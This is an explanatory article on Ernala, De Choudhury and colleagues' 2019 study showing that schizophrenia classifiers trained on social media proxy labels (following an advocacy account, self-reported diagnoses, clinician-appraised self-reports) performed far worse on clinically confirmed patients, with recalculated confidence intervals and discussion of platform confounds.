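# Ernala, De Choudhury and colleagues' 2019 study of the labels used to predict mental illness from social media

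## What did researchers use in place of a diagnosis?

Since the early 2010s, researchers have trained computer models to predict from people's social media posts whether they have a mental illness. They trained many of these models on people who seemed ill online, without checking that a clinician had diagnosed them. In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested whether such models can recognise real patients. The models for schizophrenia, an illness that disturbs thinking and emotion and can cause delusions and hallucinations, did well on people like those they were trained on but badly on patients whose diagnosis clinicians had confirmed.

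Sindhu Ernala and Munmun De Choudhury were computer scientists at Georgia Tech, and their five co-authors, including Michael Birnbaum and John Kane, did psychiatric research at Zucker Hillside Hospital in New York. They presented the paper at CHI, a large conference on how people use computers.

Researchers hope this work will lead to earlier treatment. In *A Collaborative Approach to Identifying Social Media Markers of Schizophrenia*, Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues (2017) cite a US trial in which people with psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) had gone a median of 74 weeks without treatment. Longer delays are associated with worse outcomes. If a person's language changes online before they reach a clinic, a model might detect the change. Posts also record what someone thought at the time, whereas a clinical interview relies on memory.

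### From posts to a prediction

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into groups, here people with schizophrenia and people without it. Researchers first turn each person's posts into a list of numbers. In the 2017 study, the list had 550 entries. Five hundred recorded how often the person used the most common words and short phrases in the dataset, weighted so that those found throughout the dataset counted for less. The other 50 came from LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as anger, health and first-person pronouns.

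Then comes training. The researchers feed in these lists for a few hundred people, along with a label for each person: "schizophrenia" or "control". In logistic regression, the method that worked best for the models in the 2019 paper that learned from online behaviour, the program computes

$$P(\text{schizophrenia}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k)}}$$

where each $x$ is one of the person's numbers and each $\beta$ is a weight. The program adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as it can manage. A word with a positive weight pushes a person towards "schizophrenia", and a word with a negative weight pushes the other way.

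The label is the only part of this procedure that refers to schizophrenia. If the people with that label are really campaigners, relatives and nurses, the program will learn, perhaps very accurately, how those groups write.

### Why confirmed diagnoses are scarce

Labeling a person as having schizophrenia requires a clinician, an examination and the person's consent, and the illness affects only around 1% of the US population. Ernala and colleagues list further obstacles. Patients are vulnerable and face stigma, so recruiting them is slow and raises privacy problems. A study that monitors patients' posts also needs a plan for what to do when someone appears to be in danger, and computer scientists can rarely write or carry out such a plan without clinical partners.

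Researchers can gather far more cases from public posts than by recruiting patients, as two studies in a 2022 review by Lejeune, Robaglia and colleagues, *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders*, illustrate. Birnbaum's team recruited patients from March 2016 to December 2018 and analysed the Facebook posts of 51 people with recent psychosis. Another team used posts from 16,462 users of Reddit's schizophrenia forum, with no evidence that any of them had a diagnosis. Using public data can also spare researchers an ethics review. Birnbaum and colleagues did not seek one for their 2017 study because the posts were public and they had no contact with the users.

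The shortcut is understandable and common. Five of the seven studies that Lejeune and colleagues reviewed had no clinical diagnoses. *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users* (Owen, Lynham and colleagues, 2024) lists health records, clinical questionnaires and statements like "I was diagnosed with depression" together as sources of "ground truth", the label a model should reproduce. De Choudhury has since blamed the shortcut partly on ambition, as well as on practical difficulty. In *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025), she criticises an "over-zealous attention to scaling machine learning models at all costs".

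### Three substitutes for a diagnosis

Researchers used what Ernala and colleagues call *proxy diagnostic signals*, or proxies, which are online behaviours treated as a sign that a person has a diagnosis, without checking that they do. Ernala and colleagues sorted about forty earlier papers into three groups and modelled their own tests on one study from each.

**Affiliation** counts people as ill because they follow an account, use a hashtag or belong to a community about the illness. This may wrongly include clinicians, charities and caregivers, who do these things too. As their model for this approach, Ernala and colleagues chose a 2015 paper by McManus and colleagues, *Mining Twitter Data to Improve Detection of Schizophrenia*, which compared 96 Twitter users with 200 controls. They describe its method as counting people as ill if they followed @schizotribe, an account about living with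 schizophrenia.

According to Lejeune and colleagues, McManus and colleagues required users to meet at least two of three conditions: saying in their profile that they had schizophrenia, saying so in their posts, and following @schizotribe. Following the account met only one condition, so all 96 users must also have said they had schizophrenia. For their own affiliation dataset, Ernala and colleagues required only that users follow the account, so they tested a weaker proxy than the one McManus and colleagues used.

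McManus and colleagues' best model was right 89.3% of the time, but 200 of the 296 people were controls, so answering "control" every time would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The method was also somewhat circular, because one of the model's 28 features was the share of a person's tweets that contained schizophrenia-related words. People who tweet that they have schizophrenia will tend to score high on that feature whether or not the illness has changed how they write.

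**Self-report** counts people as ill if they have posted that they were diagnosed. About twenty papers used this proxy, more than any other. The model for this approach is Mitchell, Hollingshead and Coppersmith (2015), *Quantifying the Language of Schizophrenia in Social Media*. They searched public tweets from 2008 to 2015 for statements of a diagnosis containing "schizo" or a near-spelling such as "skitzo". One of them then read each statement and removed jokes, quotations and insincere remarks, which left 174 users. The search terms also included "schizoid" and "schizotypal", which name different conditions, so they call the diagnoses "schizophrenia-related".

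They compared these users with an equal number of random Twitter users of the same gender and similar age, estimating both traits from the users' language. Their classifier reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They acknowledged that they could judge that a statement about a diagnosis looked sincere, but could not be certain that the person had been diagnosed.

Even if every statement was true, people who announce a schizophrenia diagnosis in public are unlikely to be typical because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, a hallmark of schizophrenia is believing that one does not have it. Many of the 174 seemed to be seeking information or support after a recent diagnosis, or fighting stigma. One of the word groups they used more than controls did included "schizophrenia", "mental", "illness", "health" and "care". People use these words when discussing an illness, which someone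 with schizophrenia may never do.

The last family uses evidence from outside the posts, or an expert's reading of them. It includes about a dozen varied papers, some of which gave participants a standard questionnaire, which is much closer to a diagnosis than anything on Twitter. Ernala and colleagues tested only one method from this family, the **appraised self-report**, which is a self-report that clinicians judged genuine after reading the posts around it. They based it on the 2017 paper by Birnbaum and colleagues, all five of whom are among the 2019 paper's seven authors, so they were testing their own method along with other people's.

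### What the clinicians' reading added

For the 2017 study, Birnbaum and colleagues searched Twitter for phrases such as "I was diagnosed with schizophrenia" and "told me I have psychosis", and found 15,504 users. They drew 671 of these users at random. A psychiatrist and a second mental health clinician read each person's disclosure with the ten tweets before it and the ten after. The clinicians judged 146 disclosures genuine, 424 not genuine and 101 uncertain. One of the rejected tweets was a student's announcement that "my schizophrenia article" had been approved for a presentation.

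So the clinicians excluded more than three quarters of the people whom a phrase search would have counted as ill. This is a strong argument against using the search alone, but a weaker one against Mitchell and colleagues, who also read every statement and removed the jokes. The 2017 study added clinical training and a fixed window of surrounding posts. Its two clinicians agreed well on which disclosures were genuine (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but they could both have been wrong, and neither had access to anyone's medical history.

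Birnbaum and colleagues then trained a classifier to separate the 146 genuine self-reporters from 146 random users who had never mentioned schizophrenia or psychosis. Its average accuracy was 81%. The paper's abstract gives "a mean accuracy of 88%", but the results table shows that 0.88 is the AUC (area under the curve), a different measure. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient above a random control. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the model tends to score controls above patients.

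A harder test followed. The classifier and the clinicians each judged 100 new users:

| | Clinicians: genuine | Clinicians: not genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: genuine | 14 | 37 |
| Classifier: not genuine | 4 | 45 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged people who are real cases, here 14 of 51, or 0.27. *Recall* is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, here 14 of 18, or about 0.78 (the paper prints 0.77). *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two,

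$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which comes to about 0.41 and stays low whenever either one is low. *Accuracy* is the share of all judgements that are right, here 59 of 100. Accuracy can mislead when real cases are few: a rule that called nobody genuine would have scored 82.

The drop from 81% to 59% occurred because the classifier had learned to tell sincere self-reporters from people who never mentioned schizophrenia. Its training data left out the 424 users whom the clinicians had rejected, so it had no examples of someone joking about the illness or writing an article on it. Birnbaum and colleagues mention that it misclassified a user who wrote "My parents are convinced I have schizophrenia", which suggests that at least some of the 100 were like the rejected users. The low precision is also partly due to the smaller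 share of genuine cases, which made up half of the training data but 18% of the new sample. With the same error rates, precision in an evenly split sample would have been about 0.63.

Birnbaum and colleagues concluded that the classifier flagged too many people but might serve as a first filter for clinicians. They still judged it against clinicians' reading of tweets. They wrote that confirming a diagnosis from a Twitter disclosure "remains impossible" without the person's psychiatric history.

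### Three senses of validity

The 2019 paper frames all this in terms of validity. Suppose a gym manager wants to know which members are fit. Testing them is inconvenient, so the manager counts anyone who owns running shoes as fit and trains a classifier to predict shoe ownership from what members buy at the gym's café. The classifier has *internal validity*, as Ernala and colleagues use the term, if it predicts correctly for members who weren't in its training data. It has *external validity* if it also identifies the members who do well on a treadmill test. *Construct validity* concerns whether owning running shoes measures fitness at all.

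In the 2019 paper, internal validity means performance in cross-validation. Researchers split a dataset into several parts, train the model on all but one, test it on the part they held back, and repeat for each part. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which is that a study's design rules out other explanations for its result. A model can do very well in cross-validation even when another explanation is obvious. If the self-reporters in a dataset were mostly young women and the controls mostly older men, a classifier could score highly by detecting age and gender, which is why Mitchell and colleagues matched their groups on both.

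External validity usually means that a finding holds for other people and settings. Ernala and colleagues test it by measuring how well a model trained on other people's data distinguishes clinically confirmed patients from healthy controls.

Cross-validation cannot expose a bad proxy, because the people held back for testing got their labels in the same way as the people used for training. The score measures only how well the classifier predicts the proxy. To find out how well it predicts the illness, researchers have to test it on people whose diagnoses are known. Birnbaum and colleagues seem to have anticipated this problem. In the 2017 paper, they reported that they had begun collecting social media data from consenting patients with known diagnoses of schizophrenia.

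## What did the 2019 study do and find?

By 2019, Ernala and colleagues had collected the social media archives of 88 people with clinically confirmed schizophrenia and 55 healthy controls. They set aside 20 of the patients and 9 of the controls as a test set. Then they trained four classifiers, one on each of the three proxies and one on the remaining patients and controls, and measured how well each could tell patients from controls in the test set.

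### Where the people came from

For the affiliation label, Ernala and colleagues started with the 1,847 followers of @sardaa, the Twitter account of the Schizophrenia and Related Disorders Alliance of America, which supports people with schizophrenia and their caregivers. They collected the followers' tweets from 2014 and kept only the people who used Twitter in English, which left 861. They labelled all of these people, including any caregivers, as having schizophrenia.

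The self-report dataset held 412 Twitter users who had written in 2014 that they had schizophrenia. The team found them by searching for set phrases and removed the obvious false hits by hand. For the appraised self-reports, two clinicians repeated the 2017 procedure on the disclosures of 635 users and judged 153 to be genuine. The reported kappa of 0.81 is the same as in 2017, but it covers only the "genuine" and "not genuine" verdicts. In the 2017 study, Birnbaum and colleagues disagreed mostly about ambiguous statements and usually settled on "maybe" for those, so the kappa leaves out many of the hardest cases.

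To find controls for the three proxy datasets, Ernala and colleagues took 640 users from a random sample of public tweets and dropped anyone who had mentioned schizophrenia. For each dataset, they then picked the users who were most similar to its members, with the same language and similar numbers of tweets, followers and accounts followed. This gave 539 controls for affiliation, 345 for self-report and 107 for appraised self-report. These add up to 991, more than the 640 users in the pool, so some people must have served as controls for more than one dataset. Unlike Mitchell and colleagues, the team did not match on age or gender. The matching was also loose, since the median follower of @sardaa contributed 320 tweets and the median matched control 1,113.

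The patients were between 15 and 35 years old and came from psychiatric wards and outpatient clinics. Their diagnoses were based on a screening questionnaire and the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5, in which a clinician works through the official diagnostic criteria question by question. Earlier studies had screened the healthy controls for psychiatric disorders. Everyone downloaded and shared their whole social media archive, in most cases from Facebook, whereas the proxy datasets came entirely from Twitter. The median patient had about 28,500 posts, some 17 times as many as the median self-reporter.

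### Four models and one test

Ernala and colleagues turned each person's posts into a list of 550 numbers, or features, as in the 2017 study. Many of these features do little to distinguish the two groups, so the team trimmed the list with an F-test. For each feature, this test compares the gap between the two groups' averages with the spread within each group. A word scores high if one group consistently uses it far more than the other. The team kept the 450 highest-scoring features for the Affiliation Model and the top 350 for each of the two self-report models.

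The researchers tried several algorithms, and a penalised form of logistic regression did best on all three proxies. The penalty keeps the weights small, which stops the model from relying heavily on the quirks of a few users.

The researchers followed the same steps to build the Patient Model, using data from 68 patients and 46 healthy controls. The 29 people in the test set were chosen at random from the same clinical dataset. None of the four models had been trained on their data, but the Patient Model still had an advantage because its training data came from people the same study had recruited in the same way. For the Patient Model, the test was close to one more round of cross-validation, while the proxy models were being tested on a new population and mostly on a different website.

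The cross-validation scores probably overstate the performance of all four models slightly, because the team used the same rounds of cross-validation to choose each model's settings and to report its performance. The chosen settings may have scored best partly by luck. The team did not use the test set to choose the settings.

### What happened on the patients

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, patient test | Accuracy, cross-validation | Accuracy, patient test | F1, patient test |
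|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Self-report | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Appraised self-report | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Patient | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The proxy models did fairly well in cross-validation. The Affiliation Model was right 89% of the time, compared with 61% for always answering "schizophrenia". Its accuracy was almost exactly what McManus and colleagues reported, and the appraised model's 80% was close to the 2017 study's 81%. The Self-report Model reached 72%, against Mitchell and colleagues' 82%, so Ernala and colleagues are only partly right to say that they reproduced the earlier results. They also describe the Patient Model as "better" than the proxy models at this stage, though its AUC was the lowest of the four.

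The Affiliation Model had the highest AUC in cross-validation but the lowest when tested on patients, while the Patient Model went from the lowest to the highest. A researcher who used cross-validation to choose among the three proxies would have picked the one that did worst on patients.

The published error rates show what the Affiliation Model did. It labelled 10% of the patients as ill, which is 2 of 20, and 56% of the healthy controls, which is 5 of 9. So it was right about 2 patients and 4 controls:

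$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{2+4}{29} \approx 0.21$$

The classifier flagged 7 people, 2 of whom were patients, so its precision was 0.29. Its recall was 0.10, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.15.

The Affiliation Model's AUC of 0.20 is worse than guessing. Twenty patients and 9 controls make 180 possible pairs of one patient and one control. A model that guessed would give the patient the higher score in about 90 of them. The Affiliation Model did so in about 36, and rated the healthy person as the more likely case in the other 144 or so. Reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 0.80, nearly as good as the Patient Model's, but nobody could have known to do that without confirmed diagnoses to check against. The features it used did differ between the patients and the controls, but in the opposite direction from the one it had learned on Twitter.

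The appraised model, the best of the proxies, failed differently, by labeling most people ill. It flagged 15 of the 20 patients and 8 of the 9 healthy controls, a larger share of the controls than of the patients.

### Why AUC is the figure to watch

An F1 of 0.70 hides that failure. So does an accuracy of 0.55, to a lesser degree, because more than two thirds of the people in the test were patients. Suppose a "model" ignored the posts and called all 29 people patients. The paper does not report this comparison, but the sums are easy. The accuracy would be 20 of 29, or 0.69, which beats all three proxy models and is not far below the Patient Model's 0.76. Precision would be 0.69 and recall 1, so

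$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.69 \times 1}{0.69 + 1} \approx 0.82,$$

which beats the Patient Model's 0.80. By F1, then, the best classifier in the study would be one that had read nothing.

F1 behaves this way because it doesn't count healthy people correctly identified as healthy. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, assessed 32 performance measures against two requirements. A measure should not, on average, score wrong probabilities better than correct ones. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or properly weigh the consequences of each kind of mistake. F1 was the only measure that met neither requirement. They also criticise accuracy, and recommend AUC for judging how well a model separates people with a condition from people without it.

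The rule that calls everyone ill has an AUC of 0.5, the same as random guessing, because it cannot rank anyone above anyone else. AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, not on where a model sets the cutoff between "ill" and "not ill". If patients' posts had simply lowered everyone's score by the same amount, the proxy models would have missed many patients, but their AUCs would not have changed. The AUCs fell a long way, so a badly placed cutoff cannot be the whole explanation.

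Van Calster and colleagues stress that a high AUC does not make a model useful in a clinic, and the same caution applies to the Patient Model's precision. Ernala and colleagues call it a "highly precise model" because 14 of the 15 people it flagged were patients, but most of the people in the test were patients. If the model still caught 70% of patients and wrongly flagged one healthy person in nine in a population where 1% have schizophrenia, only about 6% of the people it flagged would be patients. This estimate is uncertain because the false-positive rate was measured on only nine healthy people.

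### How much can 29 people show?

Twenty-nine is a very small number for this purpose. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 people with the condition and 100 without it when estimating an AUC. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) regard this as only a starting point in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, because the number needed also depends on the model and the setting. But they warn that small tests often lead to misleading claims about which model is better.

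Ernala and colleagues give no margins of error for the test results. They do address the small samples, reporting that the Patient Model's scores varied little between rounds of cross-validation (standard deviation 0.02). This is reassuring about the training data, but it doesn't show how much the test results would have changed with a different group of 29 people.

A rough answer is possible from the published figures. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of an AUC, which measures how much it would typically vary from one sample to another. Writing $A$ for the AUC, $n_P$ for the number of patients and $n_C$ for the number of controls,

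$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_P-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_C-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_P\,n_C}}$$

Here $Q_1$ is the chance that two random patients both score above a random control, and $Q_2$ is the chance that one random patient scores above two random controls. Without everyone's individual scores, Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. For the Affiliation Model, with $A = 0.20$, the standard error is about 0.098. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of $A$, from 0.01 to 0.39.

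The same calculation for all four models, none of it in the 2019 paper, gives:

| Model | Patients caught (of 20) | Controls cleared (of 9) | AUC | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.39 |
| Self-report | 12 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.15 to 0.61 |
| Appraised self-report | 15 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.28 to 0.74 |
| Patient | 14 | 8 | 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.97 |

These intervals are wide. With 100 patients and 100 controls, the Patient Model's interval would have run from about 0.76 to 0.88. The intervals are also approximate, especially for AUCs near 0 or 1, where the true interval is lopsided. The lower bound of 0.01 in the first row therefore shouldn't be taken literally.

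Even so, the main result holds up. All three proxy models did much worse on the patients than in cross-validation, and by more than chance can easily explain. The two intervals are closest for the appraised model, but its interval on the patients ends at 0.74, while its cross-validation interval, calculated with the same formula, starts at about 0.80. The Patient Model's advantage over the Affiliation and Self-report Models also looks real, since its interval is entirely above both of theirs. The Affiliation Model's interval stays below 0.5, so an unlucky sample of 29 people probably doesn't explain its reversed ranking.

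It is less certain that the Patient Model outperforms the appraised model. Their intervals overlap slightly, but the difference could still be real. If the two AUCs came from separate groups of people, the gap of 0.31 would have an interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.59, which just excludes zero. But both came from the same 29 people, a situation Hanley and McNeil covered in a follow-up paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983). If a sample that happens to be easy for one model tends to be easy for the other, some of the luck cancels out when one AUC is subtracted from the other, and the interval is narrower. It is wider if a sample that is easy for one tends to be hard for the other. Checking this would require each person's score from both models, and the 2019 paper gives only the totals.

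The order of the three proxies is even less certain. Ernala and colleagues conclude that "clinical appraisal leads to better predictions" than self-reports alone. On the test set, the appraised model caught three more patients than the Self-report Model but wrongly flagged one more healthy control, so it classified 16 people correctly instead of 14. If the two models' AUCs are treated as coming from separate groups, the interval for their difference is about −0.20 to 0.46. The data are therefore consistent with a large benefit from the clinicians' reading, no benefit, or even some harm. The Self-report Model's lead over the Affiliation Model is similarly uncertain, with an interval of −0.12 to 0.48.

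The Patient Model's own score probably shouldn't be taken at face value either. Its AUC was 0.82 on a test of only 29 people, against 0.76 in cross-validation, and a difference of that size could easily be luck. Later work from the same hospital supports the lower figure. *Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness* (Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues, 2020) compared 79 people who had schizophrenia or a related disorder with 70 healthy volunteers. Its model used private Facebook messages and images from the 18 months before the patients' first psychiatric hospitalisation, and reached an AUC of 0.76 in cross-validation. The two studies may share participants, and they used different parts of people's Facebook archives, so this isn't an independent replication. Still, an AUC in the high 0.70s seems a safer guess than 0.82 for a model trained on confirmed patients at this hospital.

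## Do the results show that the labels measure the wrong thing?

A bad label is only one of many reasons a model can fail on new people. Ernala and colleagues attribute much of the proxy models' failure to their labels, citing the words each model relied on and some of the people it misjudged.

### What the proxy models learned

In the Affiliation Model, the words that most strongly predicted schizophrenia included "mental health", "help", "illness", "suicide", "care" and "stigma". A nurse or a campaigner might regularly use all of these words. Several of them, including "illness" and "stigma", rarely appeared in the patients' posts. The appraised model relied on more personal words, such as "die", "alone" and "sorry", but these did not predict schizophrenia in the Patient Model either. Ernala and colleagues conclude that the proxy models identified people who talk openly about schizophrenia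 or look for support on Twitter, which the patients mostly didn't do.

Some features even had weights with opposite signs in different models. In this selection from the team's feature comparison, a positive weight counts towards schizophrenia and a negative weight counts against it. A dash means the feature was not listed for that model.

| Feature | Affiliation Model | Appraised model | Patient Model |
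|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm" | −0.825 | 0.44 | 0.002 |
| "help" | 1.632 | 0.401 | 0.0002 |
| Words about the body | 0.729 | 0.52 | −0.002 |
| Social words | 1.109 | – | −0.002 |
| Present tense | – | 0.40 | −0.002 |

Only the signs of the weights can be compared between columns, because the Patient Model's weights are hundreds of times smaller. Perhaps the team scaled that model's inputs differently, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

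The most revealing row is for "I'm", which counted against schizophrenia in the Affiliation Model but slightly towards it in the Patient Model. The negative weight suggests that followers of @sardaa used the word less than other Twitter users, as one would expect if many were organisations or professionals sharing information. Swear words also counted against schizophrenia in the Affiliation Model, which missed a patient who swore a lot. Differences like these may help explain why this model tended to rank healthy people above patients.

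Ernala and colleagues describe three other mistakes. The Affiliation Model flagged a healthy person who wrote about taking a "mental screenshot of notes" and asked "are you bad for my mental health". Both "mental" and "health" had large positive weights, and the model could not distinguish jokes from symptoms. The appraised model flagged another healthy person for words such as "creepy", "hell" and "help", which the person had used casually or about pop culture. It also failed to flag a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

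The researchers picked these people as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common each kind of mistake was. The patient who posted about travel also suggests a problem that has little to do with proxies, because a better label won't help a model detect an illness that leaves no trace in someone's posts. The team acknowledges that patients' language may not differ much from other people's, and even the Patient Model missed 6 of the 20 patients in the test.

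The Patient Model is also not a reliable guide to how people with schizophrenia write. Its strongest words included "attack", "lifetime", "pray", "burning" and "angel", but these may not reflect symptoms. The team listed features that were significant at the 5% level, and about 27 of the 550 candidates would pass that test by chance even if none of them mattered. The model was also trained on only 114 people, so a word's absence from its list is weak evidence that it has nothing to do with the illness.

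### Wrong labels or unusual people?

The study never checked whether the people in the proxy datasets had schizophrenia. Even if all 412 self-reporters did, a model trained on them would learn the words people use when they discuss their illness in public, and it could then fail on patients who post about other things. It could fail in the same way if half of the self-reporters had invented their diagnosis. The test on patients shows that the models did not transfer, but it does not show whether the self-reporters were unrepresentative of patients or their diagnoses were false.

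The choice of controls also makes it hard to tell whether the labels are at fault. Nobody in the Twitter control groups had mentioned schizophrenia, so talk about the illness would distinguish the proxy users from the controls even if every label were correct. A model trained on confirmed patients would probably learn to detect the same talk if those patients tweeted about their diagnosis and the controls never mentioned the illness.

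Some of the team's other arguments concern false labels. The clinicians who appraised the self-reports lacked collateral information, which is evidence beyond a patient's own account of their symptoms. Ernala and colleagues also object that the proxies have no basis in a theory of mental illness, whereas clinical questionnaires draw on such theories and are tested repeatedly. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a proxy, but it isn't evidence that the proxy is wrong, because a behaviour that researchers chose for convenience could still track a diagnosis well.

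Other arguments are about *population bias*, the possibility that the people sampled are unusual. People who follow a charity, people who announce a diagnosis and people under a psychiatrist's care may all use social media differently. Treatment may also change what someone posts. The proxy users' accounts were largely public, while most of the patients' accounts were private, and people may write differently for friends than for strangers. All of these differences could exist among people whose labels are correct.

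The affiliation labels are the most likely to be false, since @sardaa serves caregivers as well as patients and following it takes one click. In *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, Shani and Stade (2025) cite the study as showing that proxies such as membership of Reddit's depression forum have poor external validity. Ernala and colleagues grouped forum membership with following an account, but the only form of affiliation they tested was following @sardaa. Someone who asks a schizophrenia forum about the side effects of their medication is probably more likely to have the illness than someone who follows a charity.

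Other researchers have also drawn a stronger conclusion from the study than it supports. In *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Depression Detection*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) cite it for the view that current models "overfit" to a dataset's characteristics, meaning that they learn its quirks instead of a robust sign of illness. This describes the Affiliation Model fairly, but it may not explain the whole drop, because the proxy data and the patient data differed in another important way.

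### Could the platform explain the drop?

All the proxy data came from public Twitter posts, but 99% of the posts in the patient study came from Facebook. A model trained only on tweets might do badly on Facebook even if its labels were perfect. The paper's figures support this objection, though critics of the study don't seem to have made it in print.

The figures also suggest that the platform may have helped the Patient Model. Of the 88 patients, 73 gave the researchers Facebook data and 15 gave Twitter data. Of the 55 healthy controls, 32 gave Facebook data and 23 gave Twitter data. A rule that ignored what people wrote, and simply scored Facebook users above Twitter users, would do better than guessing. Counting each tie as half a success, its AUC would be

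$$\frac{73 \times 23 + \tfrac{1}{2}(73 \times 32 + 15 \times 23)}{88 \times 55} \approx 0.62$$

The Patient Model reached 0.76 in cross-validation, so the platform alone cannot explain its success. But hashtags, abbreviations and birthday greetings could reveal where a post came from, and such clues may explain some of the model's advantage over guessing.

The same imbalance could have hurt the proxy models. One of the Affiliation Model's top words was "mhchat", a hashtag from Twitter discussions of mental health. If features like this gave Twitter users higher scores, the model would have tended to rank healthy people above patients, because more of the healthy people had given Twitter data. A model that scored every Twitter user above every Facebook user would have an AUC of about 0.38 across the whole patient study. The Self-report Model scored about the same on the test set, but this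 may be a coincidence, and the paper does not report how many of the 29 people in the test set came from each platform. The Affiliation Model scored even lower, at 0.20, so platform differences probably don't fully explain its result.

Ernala and colleagues did consider whether they could combine the two platforms. They represented the text from each as a *word vector*, a list of numbers arranged so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two vectors,

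$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when both point in the same direction. Facebook and Twitter text had a similarity of 0.98 among patients and 0.84 among controls. The team concluded that the two sources were "linguistically equivalent".

The team later used cosine similarity to look for *dataset shift*, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The similarity to the patients' text was 0.907 for the affiliation data, 0.980 for the self-reports and 0.982 for the appraised self-reports. They treated 0.907 as a sign of the largest shift, although they had earlier accepted 0.84 as evidence that two platforms were equivalent. The two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable, because the platform test used everything people had written and the dataset-shift test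 used only the 500 most frequent words and short phrases in each group. But the team set no threshold for either test.

This similarity measure also probably can't detect differences in the words that a classifier depends on. The self-report data had a similarity of 0.980 to the patients' text, yet the model trained on them had an AUC of only 0.38 on patients. The similarity of 0.98 between Facebook and Twitter is therefore weak evidence that their text doesn't differ in ways that affect a classifier.

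The team could have run a more direct check by testing the proxy models on the 15 patients and 23 controls who gave Twitter data, since none of the models had been trained on anyone in the patient study. For an AUC near 0.5, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a margin of error of about 0.19 either way. Such an estimate is crude, but good enough to show whether the Affiliation Model still scored anywhere near the 0.95 it had reached in cross-validation. The paper does not report the proxy models' scores by platform.

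### Evidence from other datasets

Later work on depression shows that a change of platform can by itself make models perform worse. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020), in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, trained models on proxy labels from several platforms and tested them on the others. They found a "substantial loss" between platforms even though the test labels were also proxies, so this kind of drop can occur without a comparison with clinical diagnoses. They also found differences between the groups other than depression (confounding factors) that could make the models look better than they were.

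But models can also perform worse on new datasets from the same platform. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) compared three Reddit datasets, with people selected in different ways. In one, 6,805 members of the r/depression forum were labelled as depressed, and the controls came from r/AskReddit, a general question forum. The other two used self-reports. A classifier based on the language model BERT and trained on the forum dataset had an AUC of 0.98 on other people from that dataset, but 0.84 on one self-report dataset and 0.66 on the other.

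The dataset where the model scored 0.84 included posts from mental health forums, and the one where it scored 0.66 did not. A model that had partly learned to recognise conversations about mental health would produce this pattern, but the datasets differed in other ways too, so it isn't proof. Nguyen and colleagues found further evidence when they built a version that used only scores for nine symptoms, such as poor sleep and low mood, taken from the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. This version did worse on its own dataset, with an AUC of 0.92, but better on the other two, where researchers had selected people differently and it scored 0.85 and 0.78. All three datasets relied on proxies, though, so the experiment could not show whether either version recognised clinical depression.

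A model can also learn something irrelevant from correct labels. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) re-examined a widely used dataset of Twitter users who said they had been diagnosed with depression, and found that fan accounts for celebrities such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato were overrepresented. Some of these fans may well have been depressed, but a model could still learn to treat mentions of Harry Styles as a sign of depression, which would be of little use for detecting depression in people who aren't his fans.

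Harrigian and Dredze mainly wanted to know whether such labels go out of date, since people recover from depression. They matched the groups on age and gender and removed many tweets that could inflate the results, including those with mental health keywords. A classifier trained and tested on tweets from 2012 to 2015, around the time of the disclosures, had an AUC of 0.71. The AUC was 0.66 for 2015 to 2018 and 0.68 for 2018 to 2021, again with training and testing in the same period. The team could not tell whether this small decline came from outdated labels or from weaker signs of depression in the later tweets. The 0.71 is at least as relevant to the argument about proxies as the decline, because the self-reporters still wrote somewhat differently from the controls even without the most obvious talk about mental health, though depression may not be the reason.

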